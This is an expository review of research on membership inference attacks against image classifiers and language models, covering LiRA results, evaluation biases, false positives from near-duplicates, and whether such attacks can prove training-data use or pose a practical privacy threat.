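Training a single large language model costs far more than training 256 image classifiers, so until 2025 researchers mostly tried attacks without reference models, and these often did no better than guessing. It was unclear whether the attacks were too weak or the models leaked too little information about their training data. To find out, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 GPT-2-style models on web text, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters each. They then ran LiRA with 128 reference models for each target.

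The attack clearly beat guessing, but only modestly. For models trained in the usual way, with one pass over an amount of text suited to their size, the AUC was between 0.547 and 0.699. Larger models were not consistently easier to attack, with an AUC of 0.689 at 302 million parameters and 0.553 at about 1 billion. More reference models would not have helped much, since doubling them from 128 to 256 raised the AUC by 0.2%.

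Repetition did help the attacker. A model with 140 million parameters reached an AUC of 0.797 after ten passes over its data.

Of the 1,000 texts with the highest scores for Hayes and colleagues' 140-million-parameter model, 713 were members. Half of the texts in the pool were members, so random guessing would have found about 500. If only one text in 100 were a member, the same cut-off would flag about 40 non-members for every member. The correctly identified members were also hard to extract from the model. Even for the most exposed of the 713, an attacker would have needed about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of getting the model to produce the passage.

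Attacks find more members when a model has been fine-tuned on a small collection, provided the attacker has a good reference model. In *Order of Magnitude Speedups for LLM Membership Inference* (2024), LiRA with eight shadow models found 72% of members at a false-positive rate of 1% when the target, Pythia-6.9B, came from the same family as the shadow models. It found 11% when the target was Llama-7B, which came from a different family. Preparing the eight models took 110 hours. The paper's alternative, which trains small regression models, took a fraction of that time and beat LiRA on Llama-7B. The attack in *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) had an average AUC of 0.826 with a reference model, while attacks without one stayed near 0.6. On one collection, though, it found only 2.6% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, which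 was still the best result of any attack in that test.

In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) ran the most recent and cleanest test on a model's original training. They used OLMo 2 1B, an open model whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes the training data and its exact order. They matched documents in pairs by source, length and difficulty, and flipped a coin to decide which of each pair to insert. Then they repeated the last 50 billion tokens of the model's pre-training with the chosen documents in place of 0.2% of the original text chunks. They used the institute's own run as the reference. It used the same data in the same order apart from the insertions, so it was a closer reference than any real attacker could have.

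They compared it with weaker references on 4,832 pairs of documents that the model had not seen before, each inserted once. The last column shows how many matched pairs a test would need to detect, four times out of five, that the model had trained on a whole collection:

| Reference model | AUC for one document | Pairs needed for a collection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.519 | not given |
| The published model from before this stage | 0.603 | 87 |
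| A model trained on the same data in a different order | 0.745 | 14 |
| The institute's run without the inserted documents | 0.767 | 13 |

The best reference gave an AUC of 0.767, yet at a false-positive rate of 1% the attack found only 3.8% of members. If 0.2% of the tested documents were members, fewer than 1 in 100 flagged documents would be a member. With the false discovery rate held at 5%, the attack could not identify any members, even in pools where half the documents were members.

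The pairs were matched for difficulty, so the obstacle here is that the model improved on papers it had never seen. Adding many physics and computer science papers to the training data raised the log-probability of unseen arXiv papers by an average of 0.042 per token. Training on a particular paper added only about 0.023 to that, and the general improvement varied so widely from paper to paper that it hid the effect of training on a single one. This variation averages out over a matched collection, so 13 pairs are enough to detect that a collection was used in training. An attacker without non-members from the same field could easily mistake the general improvement for membership.

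Short, formulaic texts are an exception. When Banaei and colleagues set a separate cut-off for each source, the attack found 52% of members among StackExchange question-and-answer posts at a false-positive rate of 1%, but only 5.5% among arXiv papers. With one cut-off for all sources, a refined score that allows for noise in each document's tokens raised the share of members found from 3.8% to 8.8%.

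Repetition was the other exception, as Hayes and colleagues had also found. For arXiv papers inserted one, two, four and eight times, the attack found 6%, 14%, 41% and 79% of members. The groups with repeated papers had only about 100 pairs each, so one or two non-members determined each group's cut-off. Even for papers inserted eight times, only 13% of the flagged documents would be members if 0.2% of the tested documents were members.

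## How far can a measured success rate be trusted?

A second team could repeat any of these attacks correctly and still get a very different success rate. Recent studies attribute such differences to how researchers draw training sets, the quality of the target model, the random seed, and similarities between records.

### Shadow models drawn from one pool

Researchers seldom have unlimited records, so they usually train every shadow model on a random part of one fixed dataset. *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) shows that this makes attacks look stronger than they are.

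Two shadow models each trained on half of the same pool share about half of their records, so their predictions vary less than those of models trained on separate samples from the population. If every model trained on the whole pool, the choice of data would cause no variation. Drawing N training records from a pool of N₊ multiplies the variance due to the choice of data by about 1 − N/N₊. Researchers often use half the pool, which roughly halves this variance.

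This matters because the likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA) compares a record's "in" and "out" curves, and narrower curves are easier to tell apart. If both are bell curves,

AUC = Φ((mean of "in" − mean of "out") / √(variance of "in" + variance of "out"))

where Φ(u) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below u. Suppose that the means are 1 apart and each variance is 1. The AUC is Φ(0.71) = 0.76. Drawing all the training sets from a pool twice their size cuts each variance to 0.5, and the AUC rises to Φ(1) = 0.84. Training on the record has the same effect on the model in both cases.

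Jälkö and colleagues tested this on census records and pathology images by shrinking the pool while keeping the training set size fixed. As the pool shrank, the average AUC for 100 records rose further above a reference value from models trained on draws from the wider population. Dividing the variances by the factor corrects most of the error. It overcorrected on the census records when the pool was small, because some variation comes from the training algorithm and does not depend on the pool. Running the experiment with two pool sizes separates this variation from the variation that does depend on the pool.

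The higher AUC is accurate for an attacker who has a pool containing the whole training set, but few outsiders have such a pool. Carlini and colleagues trained their CIFAR models on random halves of a fixed dataset, so their results describe that attacker better than one who only has similar data.

The second weakness that Jälkö and colleagues found is in how researchers set the cut-off. Measuring a false-positive rate of 0.1% for one record takes thousands of models that did not train on it. To save computation, researchers pool the scores of all records and apply one cut-off, which controls only the average false-positive rate. For example, with a likelihood-ratio cut-off of 10, a record whose two curves are two standard deviations apart will score above the cut-off on 1.6% of models that never trained on it. If the curves are half a standard deviation apart, fewer than one in a million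 such models will give a false positive.

In their tests, pooling overstated the average share of members that the attack finds at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with rates measured record by record using 4,096 shadow models. They correct this by expressing each score as a number of standard deviations from the record's own "out" mean before pooling. With this change, 64 shadow models gave nearly the same result as the 4,096. Without it, a researcher comparing two defences could pick the wrong one.

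### Better-trained targets and borrowed cut-offs

Jebreel and Sánchez re-ran LiRA with 256 shadow models against targets trained in several ways. The first follows the 2021 LiRA paper. The second adds standard measures against overfitting, such as more varied image distortions and *dropout*, which switches off random units during training. The third keeps these measures and starts from a network already trained on ImageNet.

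| Target | Test accuracy | Test loss ÷ training loss | Members found at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, original recipe | 93.6% | 71 | 10.3% |
| CIFAR-10, less overfitting | 94.1% | 1.9 | 2.7% |
| CIFAR-10, less overfitting and pre-trained | 97.0% | 1.4 | 0.5% |
| CIFAR-100, original recipe | 69.3% | 10.2 | 15.8% |
| CIFAR-100, less overfitting | 68.2% | 1.5 | 3.1% |
| CIFAR-100, less overfitting and pre-trained | 83.6% | 1.8 | 2.4% |
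| Traffic signs, original recipe | 98.7% | 1.4 | 0.3% |
| Traffic signs, less overfitting and pre-trained | 98.9% | 1.0 | 0.1% |

On CIFAR-10, the extra measures cut the attack's success by almost three-quarters and slightly improved the model's accuracy. The pre-trained models have a different architecture, so comparing them with the other models does not isolate the effect of pre-training.

The ratio of test loss to training loss predicts the attack's success better than the train-test gap does. The first two CIFAR-10 targets differ fourfold in leakage, though their gaps are similar, at 6.3 and 4.7 points. Across 41 configurations, LiRA generally found more members where the loss ratio was higher. A developer can compute this ratio without running any attack.

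Jebreel and Sánchez also changed how the attacker sets the cut-off. Most evaluations choose the cut-off that gives the desired false-positive rate on the target's own members and non-members, which an outsider cannot identify. At a nominal rate of 0.001%, this choice also guarantees 100% precision, because 0.001% of the target's roughly 25,000 non-members is a quarter of a record, so the cut-off allows no false positives.

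A realistic attacker has to borrow a cut-off from the shadow models. Jebreel and Sánchez used the median of the cut-offs that worked on those models. The results for CIFAR-10 at the same nominal rate were:

| Target | Actual FPR | Precision if 10% of tested records are members | Precision if 1% are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original recipe | 0.002% | 99.5% | 94.7% |
| Less overfitting | 0.033% | 90.9% | 66.5% |
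| Less overfitting and pre-trained | 0.017% | 70.8% | 49.1% |

The borrowed cut-off works well on the overfitted target and poorly on the others, where the scores of members and non-members overlap more. These results are averages over 256 targets, and they varied greatly from one target to another. The 66.5% average has a standard deviation of 35 points, so an attacker would not know whether a particular list of names was mostly right. The lists were also short, and LiRA found about 56 of the second target's 25,000 members.

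### Do repeated runs flag the same records?

Changing only the random seed used in training can change an attack's measured success. *What Hard Tokens Reveal* (2026) reports an attack on a small language model, Qwen-3-0.6B, fine-tuned on clinical notes. The attack's AUC was 0.884 when the model was trained with the default seed, and 0.828 and 0.827 with two other seeds. Resampling the test records gave a standard deviation of only about 0.002, so the usual error margin would include almost none of the variation between seeds. The five attacks tested ranked in the same order with all three seeds, which suggests that comparisons between attacks are more stable than the absolute figures.

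The list of flagged records is even less stable. Jebreel and Sánchez ran their whole CIFAR-10 experiment 12 times with different seeds. They counted an image as flagged in a run if LiRA correctly flagged it in at least one of that run's models. At a nominal false-positive rate of 0.001%, for any two runs, about half of the images flagged in either were flagged in both. Across all 12 runs, LiRA flagged 4,833 of the 50,000 images at least once, but only 367 of those (7.6%) in every run. At 0.1%, it flagged 18,132 at least once and 2,748 of those (15%) in every run.

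Rankings were more stable across runs, with an average correlation of 0.83 between two runs' rankings of all the images. Two runs shared 330 of their 500 most exposed images, and about 90% of the images that dropped out of the top 1% in another run were still in the top 6%. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from images near the cut-off, so an auditor who wants to protect the most exposed records should protect a wider group than a single run flags.

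Wang and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from the same kind of instability, that a single run understates the risk if each run identifies a different part of the exposed records. They combined several attacks, each built several times, and identified five times as many CIFAR-10 members at a false-positive rate of 0.1% as the best single attack did.

Some of the variation also reflects real differences in exposure. Retraining the target changes which records it fits unusually closely, so one model can expose a record that another does not. Jebreel and Sánchez caution that their result does not make a released model safe. A patient whose record is exposed by that model is still exposed, even if training with another seed might have hidden the record.

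### Close copies of the record

The usual test assumes that the model has not seen a non-member's content, but on the web the same news story appears on dozens of sites with small changes. In *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models with and without the exact record, and with and without close copies of it, in all four combinations.

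In one study, researchers took 200 news articles that had close copies and 100 that had none, and fine-tuned 128 versions of Pythia-2.8B, an open language model. They set LiRA's cut-offs using models that had seen neither the article nor its copies, aiming for a false-positive rate of 1%. The attack then wrongly flagged 99.7% of the articles that were absent from the training data but had copies in it. For articles without copies, the false-positive rate was about 1%, as intended. In a second test, on Wikipedia passages and the older model GPT-2, the presence of similar passages raised the false-positive rate from 1.4% to 81%.

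The overall false-positive rate depends on what share of the tested non-members have a copy in the training data. If 5% had one, the rate would be 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 99.7%, or about 5.9%.

Removing duplicates before training did not prevent false alarms. Liu and colleagues removed texts that shared at least 80% of their five-token sequences and trained again. Copies that shared between 50% and 80% stayed in the data and still caused false alarms for 92% to 99% of the absent articles, when the nominal false-alarm rate was 5%. Paraphrases that shared almost no sequences caused false alarms for only 10%.

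An auditor who knew about the copies could train shadow models on them too. The next table shows how well this would work, as AUCs:

| Model | Exact record, no copies in the data | Exact record, copies in the data | Copies, exact record absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 image classifier | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| Language model, news articles | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| GPT-2 trained to classify news | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
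| GPT-2 trained to predict news text | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.89 |

When copies are in the data, the test for the exact record does little better than guessing on classifiers. A classifier learns only which label goes with the content, and the copies already teach it that. A language model also learns the wording, so the exact text can still leave a trace. The last two rows use the same network design and the same articles, so the difference comes from the training task.

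Even for language models, the auditor would have to find most of the relevant copies. With eight copies in the data and a target false-positive rate of 5%, the actual false-positive rate was 70% when the auditor accounted for one copy, 19% for two and 6% for four. Liu and colleagues advise auditors who cannot rule out copies to give no verdict on the exact record and to report only that the model has seen such content.

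That weaker conclusion may be enough to harm someone. If the hospital data includes another, nearly identical stay by the same patient, an attacker who names the wrong stay is still right that the patient is in the data. A copyright claim, however, can depend on which copy the developer used.

### False alarms among similar records

Records that merely resemble a member cause a milder form of the same problem. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, took the members that an attack had flagged most confidently. For each one, they searched another image collection for the most similar non-members of the same class, judging similarity by the activations of the target's last hidden layer. They then ran the attack on these look-alikes. The last column follows from the rates and ratios they report:

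| Attack | CIFAR-10 target | Lowest overall FPR | Times higher on look-alikes | FPR on look-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow-model attack of 2017 | LeNet | 0.79% | 57 | 45% |
| Shadow-model attack of 2017 | ResNet20 | 0.049% | 363 | 18% |
| LiRA | LeNet | 0.034% | 32 | 1.1% |
| LiRA | ResNet20 | 0.011% | 103 | 1.1% |

The ratios are large for both attacks, but LiRA wrongly flagged only about one look-alike in 90, while the 2017 attack wrongly flagged up to nearly half. The size of the effect may not carry over to better models. The two target models classified at least 97% of their training images correctly but only 58% and 75% of test images, and the look-alikes came from a different collection.

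Rezaei and Liu compare the problem with forensic practice. Laboratories calculate the chance of a random DNA match within the relevant population group, because genetic variants are more common in some groups than in others. They also cite studies of firearm examiners, whose false-positive rate was 0.02% when the right gun was always among the candidates and 1.5% when it might be missing.

Rezaei and Liu imagine a trial in which an investigator uses flagged records to accuse a developer of training on private data. The developer could respond by showing the judge similar records that the attack also flags but that were certainly not in the training data. They conclude that the attacks are better at detecting that a model has memorised a subgroup than at identifying which records in that subgroup the developer used. They would treat a positive result as a reason to investigate further, but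 not as sufficient evidence.

### Can an attack prove that a record was used?

*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that, to convince a judge, an accuser has to show that a model trained without the record would be very unlikely to behave as the accused model does. The direct way to show this is to train such models and see how they behave. Outsiders cannot do this with a commercial model, because they do not know the rest of its training data and could not afford to repeat the training.

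Zhang and colleagues argue that all the proposed substitute ways to measure the false-positive rate fail. One is to measure it on texts written after the model's training data was collected, but those texts differ from older ones in other ways, such as the events they mention. A false-positive rate for other texts may also be wrong for the disputed one. Suppose models not trained on the disputed article have a loss of 0 on it half the time, by luck, but always have a loss of 1 on other unseen articles. An accuser who treats a loss below 0.5 as proof of training would measure a false-positive rate of zero on the other articles, but the true rate for the disputed article is 50%.

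Another substitute is to compare a published article with its unpublished drafts. But once an article is public, other pages may quote or discuss it, and a model can learn its content from them without training on the article itself.

Zhang and colleagues accept some kinds of proof that a model was trained on particular data. A publisher could add a random nine-digit number to each article before posting it, then compute the model's loss on all one billion possible numbers. If the model was not trained on the article's number, the chance that this number has one of the 1,000 lowest losses is at most one in a million. The publisher does not need to retrain the model, because the randomness comes from the choice of number. Watermarks hidden in the data work similarly, but both methods require planning before publication. An accuser who did not plan ahead can still try to make the model reproduce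 a long passage word for word, which would be very unlikely if the model had never trained on the text.

These objections apply differently to developers who test their own models. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) separates an owner's audit before release from an outsider's claim about a model already in use. The owner knows the training data, can train models with and without a record, and can search the data for close copies. Zhang and colleagues agree that researchers can measure false-positive rates when they control the training. The owner also needs only to estimate how much an attacker could find out, not to prove that a record was used. Shadow-pool bias and instability between runs still affect the audit, so the owner has to correct for the bias and repeat the runs.

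### Are these attacks a practical threat?

The 2026 critical review by Jebreel and colleagues concludes that membership inference is a weak threat to privacy for models that classify or predict. It covers 13 black-box attacks, from the 2017 attack to LiRA and RMIA, in 61 combinations of attack and dataset. The review sets four conditions for a realistic attack:

| Condition | Requirement | How often it was met |
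|---|---|---|
| Little overfitting | Train-test gap of at most 10 points | 10 of the 37 combinations with enough data to check |
| Competitive target | Test accuracy within 5% of the best published result | 12 of 50 |
| Reliable accusations | At least 95% precision when 10% of tested records are members | 16 of 61 |
| Affordable | Low or moderate computing cost | 5 of 13 attacks |

No attack met all four conditions on any dataset. The 2017 attack came closest to being reliable on CIFAR-100, but its precision there falls from 97% to 78% when only 10% of the tested records are members.

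Fifth, the review argues that an attacker can be certain of a person's hidden attribute only if the training data covers the whole population, because otherwise the matching record might belong to someone else. But if the data covers everyone, the attacker already knows that the person is in it. Jebreel and colleagues advise developers not to use protections that reduce accuracy, such as differential privacy, unless their data meets the conditions for disclosure. They also suggest that regulators could relax their rules.

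Critics reply that the review's argument about hidden attributes doesn't cover cases where membership is itself the secret, as with a model trained only on one clinic's HIV patients. Those patients are at risk even if the clinic treats only a small share of the people with HIV in its city. The review itself mentions such cases.

The review also grades published experiments, so an attack tested only on a poor target might still work on a good one. Its limit on computation is strict as well. One attack on MNIST met the other three conditions and failed only because it needed 50 extra models, although models for handwritten digits can be very small. However, that attack identified just one member, which is weak evidence of a serious threat. The re-run of LiRA on less overfitted targets, which shares three authors with the review, supports the review more strongly.

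The most serious problem is that an average success rate hides the people at greatest risk. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) measured attacks record by record at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The attack found 4% of members on average, but its success rate on a single record could reach 99.9%. If the attacker initially thought there was a 1% chance that such a person was in the data, a positive result would raise that estimate to about 91%.

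The review's evidence suggests that an outsider would learn little about the typical person from a well-trained classifier. That isn't enough to justify releasing a model without checking individual records, because an attack with a low average success rate can still identify a few patients' records as training data with near certainty.
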